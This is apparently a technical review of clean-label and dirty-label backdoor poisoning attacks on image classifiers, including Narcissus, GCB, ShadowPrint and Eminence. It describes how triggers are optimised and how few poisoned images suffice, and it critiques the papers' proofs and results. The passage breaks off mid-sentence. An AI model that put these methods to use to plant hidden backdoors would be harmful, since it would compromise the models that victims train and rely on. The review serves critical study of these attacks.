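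To attack CIFAR-10 with "bird" as the target class, Zeng and colleagues trained a surrogate on TinyImageNet and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10's birds for five epochs (passes through the data). They optimised the trigger on the same birds, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trigger therefore makes the surrogate more confident that a bird is a bird, whereas Zhao and colleagues optimised theirs to pull other classes across the boundary. Both methods give the same trigger in the two-class linear classifier, because the gain $\sum_i a_i \delta_i$ doesn't depend on the image, but the triggers may differ in a deep network. Zeng and colleagues argue that the direction towards the inside of a class depends mostly on that class's own images, so the attacker can find it without images from the other classes.

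The attacker adds the trigger to a few randomly chosen bird images without changing their labels. At test time, they add the trigger at three times its training strength, so pixel values can change by up to 48.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Best other clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 people) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% | 1.6% |
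| TinyImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.8% | 4.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on all three datasets. The attack also worked when the surrogate and victim were poorly matched. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10, and success ranged from 82% to 100%. A surrogate trained without any CIFAR-10 bird images still produced a trigger with 86% success, although the trigger optimisation did use bird images.

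The comparison with dirty-label attacks is less one-sided on CIFAR-10, where the BadNets patch reached 88% and Blended 78% with the same 25 images. These results are hard to reconcile with the comparison by Feng and colleagues, in which both attacks needed a poison rate of at least 7%, or 140 times as many images, to pass 90%. On TinyImageNet, though, both attacks stayed below 1% with 50 images. An optimised trigger seems to matter more when the dataset has many classes.

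### Features that ordinary images already have

Some attackers, such as dishonest annotators, can change the labels of training images but not the images themselves. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dirty-label attack for this case, called GCB, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. It looks for a feature that some training images already have, mislabels the images that show it most clearly, and adds the same feature to other images at test time.

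Three networks, trained together, find the feature. A generator redraws an image in one of two styles, depending on whether a switch is set to 0 or 1. A discriminator learns to distinguish redrawn images from real ones, which forces the generator to produce realistic images. A recogniser learns to predict the switch setting from the redrawn image, which forces the two styles apart. All three networks also receive the image's true class, to encourage a difference between the styles that is unrelated to class. On most datasets the resulting difference was colour, and on handwritten digits it was stroke thickness.

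The recogniser then scores how closely each real training image outside the target class resembles style 1, and the attacker relabels the highest-scoring images. At test time, the generator redraws any image in style 1.

Xu and colleagues report that a poison rate of 0.1% lowers clean accuracy by 0.2% on average and by at most 0.5% in any class. At that poison rate, the attack success rate was 98.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% on CIFAR-100, where the attack needed a poison rate of 0.5% to exceed 90%. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% means 50 images if the rate refers to the whole training set, as in the conference version of the paper, or 45 if it refers only to images outside the target class, as in the extended version.

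This trigger is designed to be closer to neutral than positive. In terms of the toy network, GCB benefits from a large $h$, because the redrawn images show the chosen feature more strongly than the relabelled ones. The victim network learns the feature quickly, reaching nearly 100% success in four epochs, compared with 11 for the BadNets patch. However, the feature is no longer zero in clean images, so an ordinary test image with the right colours may also get the target label. This is probably why older clean-image attacks reduced accuracy so much. FLIP, for example, often reduced it by more than 8% on average when its success rate exceeded 50%.

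Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the attack's success. If the victim network gives the target label to all but a share $\delta$ of images like the relabelled ones, and the redrawn images differ from those by a total variation distance of $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{attack success rate} \ge 1 - \delta - \epsilon.$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, at least 93% of redrawn images get the target label. The bound holds for any classifier, but only the experiments support the claim that 45 relabelled images are enough to make $\delta$ small.

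Those experiments gave the generator the true class of every test image, which an attacker would normally have to supply or guess. When Xu and colleagues removed the class information from all three networks, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 at the 0.1% rate, but the generator tended to turn every image into nearly the same picture. A new classifier trained on these redrawn images with their original labels was 14% accurate, compared with 91% for the full method. The reduced version could therefore score well by erasing most of the original image, which people would not usually call a backdoor.

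### The same trigger on a clean model

A trigger that already points towards the target class may move an image into that class without any poisoning, in which case it is an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The attack success rate alone therefore doesn't measure how much of the attack's success comes from the poison. To measure this, researchers can train the same architecture in the same way on clean data, add the trigger at full test strength to images from other classes, and count how many get the target label. The backdoor's contribution is the increase in that count after poisoning.

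Among these four attacks, only Huang and colleagues report this control. Their attack computes a separate perturbation for each image and target class, changing each pixel value by at most about 13. For the control, they trained two clean networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture but different starting weights, made the triggers on one, and tested them on the other. They then repeated the test on networks trained with 1% dirty-label poison.

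| Trigger | Clean network | Network trained with 1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74.8% | 99.9% |
| Neutral (BadNets patch) | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Neutral (Marksman, a learned trigger) | 0.6% | 32.8% |
| Negative | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the BadNets patch's success comes from the backdoor, whereas the positive trigger had about three quarters of its final success before any poisoning. With 500 poisoned images, this head start made no practical difference, since both triggers ended at 99.9%. If positive triggers do reduce the number of poisoned images needed, the benefit should appear at lower poisoning rates, which this comparison doesn't include.

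Another of their experiments comes closer to a test with few poisoned images. They spread the poison over all the classes so that the attacker can later choose any of them as the target. On TinyImageNet, a 1% poison rate leaves about five poisoned images for each of the 200 classes. Positive triggers succeeded 22% of the time and neutral patches 0.2%. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the positive triggers worked on a clean TinyImageNet network, so some or all of this large advantage could have existed without poisoning.

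The attack also relies more on the backdoor when the surrogate used to make the triggers is a poor match for the victim's network. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with weaker triggers, those made on an EfficientNet, whose architecture differed from the victim's, succeeded on 41% of images when the victim was clean and 82% after poisoning, a gain of 41 percentage points. For triggers made on a network that matched the victim's, the success rate rose from 76% to 97%, a gain of 21 points.

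It is unknown whether Narcissus's 97% success rate comes mostly from the backdoor or mostly from the perturbation itself. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 network but don't say which trigger they used on it, and in a later experiment they mark the success rate without poison as not applicable. Their test-time trigger can change pixels almost four times as much as the one Huang and colleagues used, which should make it more effective on a clean network, but one shared pattern is usually weaker than a perturbation tailored to each image.

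Indirect evidence suggests that poisoning matters in the other two attacks. In the video experiments, success dropped sharply when Zhao and colleagues poisoned less than 20% of the target class, which wouldn't happen if the patch alone caused the misclassifications. GCB's success rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 46% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 97% at 1%. Unless poisoning at 0.1% makes the trigger less effective, the trigger can't work on more than about 46% of images on a clean network, so at least half of the success at 1% comes from the backdoor.

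The missing control also makes defences harder to judge. Completely removing the backdoor would only lower the success rate of Huang and colleagues' positive trigger to about 75%, which is its rate on a clean network. Anyone who didn't know the clean network's rate would probably conclude that the defence had failed.

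## Triggers that gather all images in one place between the classes

A positive trigger pushes images towards one class, so the attacker has to pick that class before designing the trigger. In another design, the attacker first looks for a pattern that gives images of every class nearly the same features, without considering the target class, and then uses a few poisoned images to attach a label to that spot in feature space.

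Two related attacks work this way. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced ShadowPrint in *Poison in the Well*. Five of that paper's six authors then worked on Eminence, which was presented in *The Eminence in Shadow* at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026. Both attacks reportedly need only five poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and their success rates are high in almost every experiment. However, the theory behind Eminence assumes its most important step, and some of the claims about the attack don't match the results.

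### Gathering first, labelling second

In an ordinary backdoor attack, training has to teach the network to respond in the same way to all triggered images, whatever they show, and to connect that response to the target class. BadNets relies on the poisoned images to teach both. Feng and colleagues designed ShadowPrint's trigger to produce the common response before the victim starts training, so that the poisoned images only have to connect it to the target class.

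Both attacks mix a pattern $\varphi$ into the whole image with Blended's formula, $x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\varphi$. The attacker optimises $\varphi$ on a surrogate model, starting from random noise. They blend it into a batch of images from different classes, compute the feature vectors, and change $\varphi$ slightly to bring those vectors closer together. They then repeat this with the next batch. Eminence measures closeness by the average distance between pairs of triggered images,

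$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agg}}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\big\| F(x_i') - F(x_j') \big\|_2,$$

where $F$ is the surrogate's feature extractor.

Here are two cats and two dogs in the toy network, first without a trigger and then with two imaginary triggers that gather them in different places:

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | (3, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.65 |
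| Gathered between the classes | (2.1, 2) | (2, 2.1) | (1.9, 2) | (2, 1.9) | 0.16 |
| Gathered at the cat prototype | (3.1, 1) | (3, 1.1) | (2.9, 1) | (3, 0.9) | 0.16 |

Suppose the attacker gathers the images between the classes and wants the network to classify them as dogs. The cat score exceeds the dog score by at most 0.1 for these four images, so adding a constant of 0.11 to the dog score changes their labels. The clean cats keep their labels because their cat scores exceed their dog scores by 1 and 2. Without a trigger, the same method would need a constant above 2 to change the label of Cat 1, which would also misclassify the average clean cat.

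Gathering could also explain why these attacks work about as well with true labels as with false ones. With a positive trigger, a correctly labelled dog gives training a much weaker push than a mislabelled cat. But if a gathering trigger moves both pictures to $(2, 2)$, the final layer receives the same features and the same label, "dog", for both. The scores are tied at that point, so each picture gives a push of 0.5.

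A trigger that gathers features perfectly would give the final layer nearly the same input for every picture, so the network would have little more than a single point to memorise. Chen and colleagues' five-image attack from 2017 was easy for a similar reason, since the network only had to memorise one face. The victim trains its own feature extractor, though, so this explanation works only if the trigger gathers features there as it does in the surrogate.

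### Where the gathering comes from

Blending does little to gather images by itself. The difference between two triggered images is

$$x_i' - x_j' = (1-\alpha)(x_i - x_j),$$

since the pattern is the same in both and cancels out. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the images are still 80% as far apart as before. If the feature extractor were linear, its features would also stay 80% as far apart, and no choice of $\varphi$ could change that.

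An attacker can exploit the fact that a deep network is not linear. Many of its units output $\max(0, u)$, which is zero whenever the input $u$ is negative. Suppose two images give a unit inputs of 1 and 3. Blending reduces these to 0.8 and 2.4, and a pattern that contributes $-3$ takes them to $-2.2$ and $-0.6$. The unit then outputs zero for both images, which removes the difference between them. A pattern that does this to enough units, or makes other units respond much more strongly to the pattern than to the picture, will gather the images' features in one place. Zhang, Benz and colleagues saw something similar in universal perturbations, which affected the scores far more than the image did.

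Feng and colleagues describe Eminence's optimisation as making the triggered features less spread out than the clean ones, so that the ratio of the two spreads is below 1. This claim is weaker than it looks, because in a linear extractor, blending in a plain grey rectangle would already give a ratio of 0.8. The attack needs a ratio well below 1.

ShadowPrint's loss uses angles instead of distances. As printed, it is

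$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\langle Z_i, Z_j \rangle}{\|Z_i\|\,\|Z_j\|},$$

where $Z_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th triggered image and $N$ is the number of images. Each term is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Feng and colleagues write that minimising this loss makes the vectors more similar, but it does the opposite. The cat and dog prototypes, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, have a cosine of 0.6. Moving both to $(2, 2)$ raises it to 1, so an algorithm that minimises the sum would avoid that move. The formula is probably missing a minus sign, and anyone who implemented it literally would scatter the features.

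Even with the sign corrected, a cosine does not depend on length. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 10)$ have a cosine of 1 although they are almost 13 units apart. Eminence's distance loss avoids this problem.

### Nothing in the loss puts the images between the classes

The two gathered sets of points in the table have the same average distance, 0.16, although one is on the cat–dog boundary and the other is on top of the cat prototype. Shifting all the triggered features by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged, so Eminence's loss is the same whether the cluster is between the classes or in the middle of one.

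Feng and colleagues argue that training on batches of mixed classes forces the trigger to gather images between the classes, because a bias towards one class's prototype would increase the loss for images from the others. But if the trigger moved all the images to the cat prototype, the dogs would be as close to the cats as at any other shared point, and the loss would be just as low.

Their argument is more plausible if the trigger is too weak to gather the images completely, because the middle is then easier to reach on average. The four toy images are on average 1.06 units from $(2, 2)$ but 1.41 units from the cat prototype. However, distance in feature space may be a poor guide to what a pixel pattern can do. The universal perturbations of 2016 also had no target class, yet they sent most images into a few dominant classes.

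The trigger could also gather the images near the origin by switching off most of the units in the last feature layer. If all the class prototypes have the same length, as they do in the toy network, the origin is equally far from all of them. A cluster there would be between the classes in the sense that Feng and colleagues need, though it might be far from every clean image.

Whether this explains why a few poisoned images are enough depends on where the cluster is. If it is between the classes, the network can relabel it with a small change to its decision boundary. If it is on top of the clean cats, the network can't label it "dog" without misclassifying those cats, unless the triggered images differ from them in some other direction. An attacker could check the cluster's location by running triggered images through a clean network. A tight cluster deep inside one class would get that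 class's label with a large margin, while a cluster between the classes would get small margins.

### The band-inclusion proposition

Eminence's second proposition is meant to show that the triggered features are in the ambiguous band for every pair of classes at once. The band for a pair is the strip around the plane halfway between the two class prototypes. For a feature vector $z$, let $\Delta_{a,b}(z)$ be the signed distance to the halfway plane between classes $a$ and $b$, which is the inner product that defines the band divided by the distance between the two prototypes.

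The proposition makes three assumptions:

- **Separated prototypes:** no two class prototypes point in the same direction.
- **A tight cluster:** the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, and this keeps every triggered feature within a radius $R(\varepsilon)$ of the cluster's centre $\bar z$.
- **Prototype balance:** the centre is within $\kappa$ of every halfway plane, so $|\Delta_{a,b}(\bar z)| \le \kappa$ for all pairs.

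It concludes that

$$|\Delta_{a,b}(z_i')| \le \kappa + R(\varepsilon)$$

for every triggered feature $z_i'$ and every pair of classes. The proof is the triangle inequality. If the centre is at most $\kappa$ from a plane and a point is at most $R(\varepsilon)$ from the centre, the point is at most $\kappa + R(\varepsilon)$ from the plane.

The proposition is correct, but it places the images between the classes only because the balance assumption already places the centre there. Both toy clusters have a radius of 0.1. For the one at $(2, 2)$, $\kappa$ is 0, so every point is within 0.1 of the cat–dog halfway line. For the one at the cat prototype, $\kappa$ is 1.41, so every point is within 1.51 of the line. The proposition still holds there, but a band that wide contains both prototypes.

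Balance is also hard to satisfy, because the centre must be close to 45 halfway planes with CIFAR-10's ten classes and 19,900 with TinyImageNet's 200. Feng and colleagues report no value for $\kappa$, although they could have computed it from the prototypes and the triggered features on their surrogate. The proof uses the separation assumption only to guarantee that no two prototypes coincide, so that the formula never divides by zero.

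The assumption of a tight cluster has problems too. The loss is an average, but the radius depends on the worst case. If 127 images in a batch of 128 had identical features and the last was 10 units away from them, the average pairwise distance would still be only about 0.16. The proof allows for this with a radius that grows with the square root of the batch size, which makes the guarantee weak for large batches. It also uses squared distances, although the loss in the main text doesn't square them. The radius covers only the images in the batch, but the attack has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

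Feng and colleagues add a convergence result to show that the optimisation finds a good trigger. They show that the gradient of the loss becomes small after enough steps and treat this as reaching an approximately minimal loss, but a small gradient doesn't imply that. In a linear extractor, the pattern cancels out and the gradient is zero for every $\varphi$, so the algorithm would converge before its first step without gathering the images.

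This analysis concerns only the surrogate. The victim's network has its own feature space and prototypes, so the proposition couldn't explain why the trigger transfers even if $\kappa$ were known to be small.

### Two different objectives

The description of Eminence begins with another objective altogether. In their definition of the problem, Feng and colleagues choose $\varphi$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big\| F(x_i') - \mu_t \big\|_2^2,$$

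where $\mu_t$ is the prototype of the target class. This pulls every triggered image into the target class. With "dog" as the target, a toy image at $(2, 2)$ would contribute 2 to the sum and one at the dog prototype would contribute nothing, so the minimum is inside the class and not between classes. An attack built on this objective would use a positive trigger and would belong with those in the previous section.

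The algorithm uses the gathering loss and doesn't take the target class as an input. Feng and colleagues say their optimisation doesn't collapse the features onto any prototype, unlike methods that align them with one. They describe the gathering loss as the form they implemented, so the experiments presumably tested that version.

With the gathering loss, an attacker can use the same trigger for any target class and choose the class after making the trigger. A positive trigger already pushes images towards its target class before any poisoning, whereas a gathering trigger would do so only if its cluster happened to fall in that class's region. If the cluster is tight, the gathering trigger's success rate on a clean network should therefore be close to either 0% or 100%. Neither paper reports this clean-network rate, but a high success rate after poisoning would be hard to explain as luck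 if it recurred with several target classes.

### Results with five or ten poisoned images

Feng and colleagues tested Eminence at a poison rate of 0.01%, which is five images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ten for TinyImageNet. They attacked three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG13-BN) and three transformers or transformer hybrids (ViT, SimpleViT and CCT), each with dirty and clean labels in the white-box, gray-box and black-box settings. For the transformers, they designed the gray-box and black-box triggers on a ResNet-34.

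The ranges below cover both kinds of label and all three networks in each group. Changes in clean accuracy are in percentage points.

| Victims | Dataset | White-box success | Gray-box success | Black-box success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 94.3–99.9% | 96.2–100% | 99.0–100% | −1.9 to +0.3 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 99.3–100% | 99.4–100% | 99.8–100% | −3.6 to +0.9 |
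| Convolutional | TinyImageNet | 98.9–99.9% | 99.8–100% | 100% | −7.6 to −2.2 |
| Transformer | CIFAR-10 | 93.8–99.9% | 90.2–97.4% | 88.1–96.6% | −1.1 to +0.4 |
| Transformer | CIFAR-100 | 99.4–100% | 90.3–96.7% | 87.4–96.3% | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| Transformer | TinyImageNet | 99.9–100% | 93.8–99.8% | 90.7–99.6% | −1.5 to −0.1 |

In the default setup, a white-box attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.4% with dirty labels and 99.8% with clean labels. Feng and colleagues say that all their results on convolutional networks are above 99%, but four of the 54 are between 94.3% and 98.9%, all of them for clean-label attacks. They make the same claim for white-box attacks on transformers, where four of the six CIFAR-10 results are below 99%. When they designed the trigger on a ResNet-34 and attacked a transformer, 16 of 36 results were below 93%, including two below 90%.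 These rates are still very high for so few images.

Knowing the victim's architecture didn't make the attack more successful against convolutional networks. The clean-label attack on a VGG13-BN trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded 94.3% of the time when the surrogate had the same architecture and 100% of the time when it didn't. The attack used only five poisoned images, so this difference could depend on which five the attacker picked. Zeng and colleagues also found that a matching surrogate wasn't always the best one for Narcissus. Against transformers, however, white-box attacks generally worked best.

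ShadowPrint's results on the three convolutional networks are similar. With a ResNet-34 surrogate and five poisoned images, it succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with dirty labels and on 96.2% with clean labels. Feng and colleagues also tested transfer when the attacker had neither the victim's data nor its architecture. A trigger optimised on a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100 images succeeded 91.3% of the time against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 85.9% against a CIFAR-10 VGG13-BN, and 100% against both architectures on TinyImageNet. The higher success on TinyImageNet may be partly because, at the same poison rate, the poison makes up 20 times as large a share of the target class there as on CIFAR-10.

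The attacker needs more images to make the trigger than to poison the training set. When the attacker had 5% as many images as the victim's training set (2,500 for CIFAR-10), Eminence succeeded 89.9% to 92.5% of the time. With 15% to 20%, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. When the attacker had 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ShadowPrint succeeded 93.3% to 99.8% of the time across nine pairs of surrogate and victim models. With 20%, it succeeded at least 99.7% of the time for every pair.

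### The comparison with other attacks

Feng and colleagues also compared Eminence with earlier attacks at very low poison rates. On CIFAR-10, Eminence succeeded 99.0% of the time, while the next best attack, Narcissus, succeeded 39.1% of the time. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, most of the other attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time.

The Narcissus figure is believable, since Zeng and colleagues reached 97.4% with 25 images. But Narcissus needs less data and changes each pixel value in its poisoned images by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, while a blend with $\alpha = 0.2$ can change a pixel by up to 51. The overview of the rival attacks lists no trigger strengths, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from gathering features and how much from a stronger pattern.

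Eminence's advantage in poison rate is also smaller than claimed. Feng and colleagues describe 0.01% as an order of magnitude below the strongest earlier methods, but their own list gives Narcissus a minimum of 0.05%, only five times as high. The list's 7% minimum for BadNets and Blended also looks far too high. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) independently measured ten attacks and found that 0.3%, or 150 images, was enough on CIFAR-10, where BadNets reached 100% attack success and Blended 94.8%. The older attacks did worse on datasets with more classes, but Blended still reached 84.2% on TinyImageNet.

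A more informative comparison would use an unoptimised noise pattern with the same $\alpha$ and the same five images. Chen and colleagues' random pattern, which was not optimised to gather images, needed only 11 poisoned images on a frozen face network. Blended's failure in the low-rate comparison suggests that optimisation helps, but its cartoon pattern is quite different from full-image noise. The published ablations of ShadowPrint and Eminence vary the blend weight and the amount of surrogate data, and ShadowPrint's also vary the poison rate. None of them replaces the optimised pattern with unoptimised noise, so the contribution of the gathering loss remains unknown.

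### An accuracy loss that ten images can't explain

Feng and colleagues state that Eminence reduces clean accuracy by less than 0.5%. That is roughly right for many of the CIFAR-10 results, but in all 18 TinyImageNet results for convolutional networks, accuracy falls by at least 2.2 percentage points. The average loss is 4.4 points and the largest is 7.6.

Such losses would reveal the attack, but the poison probably didn't cause them. The ten poisoned images are only one in 10,000 of the training images, while the average loss of 4.4 points means 440 more errors on TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images. The same number of poisoned images lowered the transformers' accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 50 images with Narcissus, which lowered a TinyImageNet network's accuracy by 0.17 points. Tajalli and colleagues tried nine data-poisoning attacks with about 300 poisoned images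 each, and none lowered accuracy by as much as one point.

ShadowPrint shows the same pattern. Its poisoned TinyImageNet networks were about 3 to 7 points less accurate than the clean baselines, and adding more poison made no consistent difference. With triggers from a ResNet-34, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 45.4% with ten poisoned images and to 45.8% with 50. This suggests that the poison didn't cause the drop, since five times as much should have lowered accuracy further.

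The most likely explanation is that the clean baselines were trained differently from the poisoned networks, perhaps for longer. A similar difference may explain why convolutional networks lost 1.5 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy with five poisoned images in Eminence's black-box runs on CIFAR-100. If so, the attack may do as little harm to clean accuracy as Feng and colleagues claim, but their TinyImageNet figures can't confirm it.

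The victim models were also less accurate than usual. ShadowPrint's clean ResNet-18 was 92.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 50.8% on TinyImageNet, compared with 94.7% and 59.2% in Tajalli and colleagues' work and 95.6% and 64.8% in Zeng and colleagues'. A network's training schedule can affect how well it learns rare examples, so the attacks might perform differently on better-trained models.

### How visible the trigger is

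Feng and colleagues call Eminence's poisoned images visually indistinguishable from clean ones. The blend formula makes this doubtful. The change to a pixel is

$$x' - x = \alpha(\varphi - x).$$

On a scale of 0 to 255, a black pixel under a white part of the trigger changes by $0.2 \times 255 = 51$. In a patch of sky where every pixel is 200, the blended values can range from 160 to 211, so neighbouring pixels can differ by up to 51.

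Eminence limits $\varphi$ to limit the visible change, but this doesn't work because the trigger can change the image even when $\varphi$ is zero everywhere, which satisfies any limit. If pixel values start at zero for black, the trigger then darkens each pixel by 20%, taking white from 255 to 204. The initial definition of the problem limits the change itself, but the algorithm limits only $\varphi$.

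A smaller weight would hide the pattern better, but the attack then stops working reliably. ShadowPrint's ablation used nine pairs of surrogate and victim on CIFAR-10:

| Blend weight | Largest possible pixel change | ShadowPrint's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 20.0–56.8% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 99.1–100% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 100% |

Eminence's success follows a similar curve. Feng and colleagues describe it as modest at a weight of 0.05 and rising sharply towards 100% as the weight approaches 0.2.

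The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a standard measure of how much a trigger changes an image, and it is higher when the squared change is smaller. *IU* (2026), another backdoor attack, uses a PSNR threshold to control how perceptible its triggers are. Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 21 decibels for Blended on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a typical change of about 23 per pixel value. The largest change was about 49, close to what a weight of 0.2 allows. WaNet and BppAttack, which were designed to be hard to see, scored 31.5 and 40.5 decibels. Tajalli and colleagues didn't measure ShadowPrint or Eminence, but a trigger made entirely of black and white pixels, blended into a mid-grey image at a weight of 0.2, would score 20.

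How easily a person notices the pattern also depends on the picture. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that on ImageNet pictures, a Blended trigger using the Hello Kitty pattern is easy to spot on a plain white area and much harder to see on a complex background. CIFAR-10's images are only 32 pixels wide and already look rough. Someone checking the dataset would also have to come across one of the five poisoned images among 50,000, with no clean copy to compare it with. The trigger may therefore escape notice during training even though it is visible. A person looking at a triggered test image would be more likely to notice it.

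### No independent replication

No other research group appears to have published a replication of either attack, although the code for Eminence is public. The October 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues includes Narcissus but neither of the gathering attacks.

Their results suggest that a replication could produce different success rates. At a poison rate of 0.3%, Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When they retrained four other attacks from different random starting points, the success rates of three barely changed, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, even though 5% of the training images carried its trigger. Feng and colleagues give a single success rate for each combination of network, dataset and setting, and don't report how much it varies between runs. Variation is a particular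 concern with five poisoned images, because replacing one changes a fifth of the poison.

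## Why a few labelled points might move a boundary

A trigger can bring images close to a boundary, but the poisoned images still have to change the classifier, and five of them contribute only one in 10,000 terms of the training loss. Feng and colleagues argue that labelled points between the classes have far more effect than you would expect from their number. They use influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would change if its training set changed slightly.

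### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the tool into modern machine learning. Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ images, so the slope of that loss is zero. A new image with loss gradient $\nabla\ell$ tilts the average loss by $\nabla\ell/N$, and the minimum moves to where the slope of the original loss cancels the tilt. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, the move is approximately

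$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla\ell.$$

With a single parameter, $H$ is one number, the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is 2 and $N$ is 50,000, an image with a gradient of $-1$ moves the parameter by $1/(2 \times 50{,}000) = 0.00001$. If the curvature is 0.0005, the same image moves it by 0.04, which is 4,000 times as far. A single image can therefore move the parameter much further where the loss is nearly flat.

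Feng and colleagues write the effect of all the poisoned images as

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{(x', y')} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x'), y'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Koh and Liang's formula has no $\eta$, and it doesn't seem to belong here. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ already gives the whole distance to the new minimum, however small the steps that training takes to get there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the extra factor makes the poison look ten times weaker.

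### How hard a labelled point pushes

With two classes, an image's gradient in the final layer is its feature vector multiplied by the push from earlier, one minus the probability of the image's label. The push depends on how far the true class leads and on whether the label is true:

| Lead of the true class | Push with the true label | Push with the false label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
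| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |

Among correctly labelled images, one on the boundary pushes 200 times as hard as one with a lead of 6, but among mislabelled images, one on the boundary pushes only about half as hard as one deep inside the wrong class. Koh and Liang likewise noted that ambiguous and mislabelled images both have high loss and so are effective points to attack.

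Feng and colleagues state that a relabelled sample near the boundary changes the parameters ten times as much as an interior point of equal length, but none of their tables or figures shows this measurement. The claim is plausible if the interior point keeps its true label. If both points are mislabelled, the interior one has the larger gradient, and only a difference in curvature could make the sample near the boundary change the parameters more.

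A point near the boundary needs a smaller change in the weights to cross it. In the toy network, suppose a poisoned image at $(2, 2)$ has the label "dog". One gradient step of size $s$ adds $s \times (1, 1)$ to the dog weights and subtracts it from the cat weights, which lowers the cat's lead by $8s$ for every image whose two features add up to 4. The triggered cat at $(2.1, 1.9)$ leads by 0.2, so the network classifies it as a dog once $s$ passes 0.025. The average clean cat leads by 2 and is still classified as a cat until $s$ reaches 0.25. An average cat mislabelled as "dog" has a push of 0.88 instead of 0.5, but it takes a step of 0.11 to change even its own classification.

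### The first proposition

Feng and colleagues formalise this intuition in Proposition 1. They claim that if the training data includes $k$ poisoned images in the ambiguous band, all labelled with the target class, the share of the band that the trained network fails to assign to that class is $O(e^{-k})$, while the loss of clean accuracy grows only in proportion to the change in the parameters.

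The proof makes five assumptions:

- The classifier's last stage is linear.
- No feature vector is longer than $R$, and no image's loss gradient is longer than $G$.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least $\lambda_{\min}$.
- Few clean images have small margins. The share with a margin between $-t$ and $t$ is at most $\nu t$.
- Each poisoned image changes the parameters independently of the others, and the changes add up.

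The first step bounds the change in the parameters. The $k$ gradients add up to at most $kG$, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ lengthens a vector by at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$, so

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \frac{\eta k G}{N \lambda_{\min}} = \rho.$$

Next comes the attack itself. At a point $z$ in the band, the proof assumes that the target class trails by at most $\varepsilon$. The $i$-th poisoned image raises the target's score relative to the other class by some amount $Y_i$, which lies between $-B$ and $B$ and has a positive average $\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far below its average. Here, the chance that the total gain is less than half its expected value of $k\mu$ is at most

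$$e^{-(k/8)(\mu/B)^2}.$$

Outside that unlucky case, the target gains at least $k\mu/2$. If this is more than $\varepsilon$, the label at $z$ changes.

The algebra in this step is right, but the result depends mainly on the average being positive. Feng and colleagues say that the attack is constructed so that $\mu > 0$, which amounts to assuming that the poison moves the boundary in the direction the attacker wants. It won't necessarily do so. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to separate handwritten ones from sevens, many training images of a seven made it less confident about a particular test image of a seven.

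The assumption is safe near a poisoned image. With two classes and a positive-definite Hessian, the influence formula implies that adding an image always raises its label's score on that image, and points with nearly the same features get nearly the same increase. But the proof requires a positive average everywhere in the ambiguous band, which extends without limit in most directions.

### How far five poisoned images reach

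The condition $k\mu/2 > \varepsilon$ determines how wide a band the poison can relabel. By the bound on the parameters, one poisoned image changes them by at most $\eta G/(N\lambda_{\min})$, so $B$ is at most $2R\eta G/(N\lambda_{\min})$. The average $\mu$ can't be larger than $B$, which leaves

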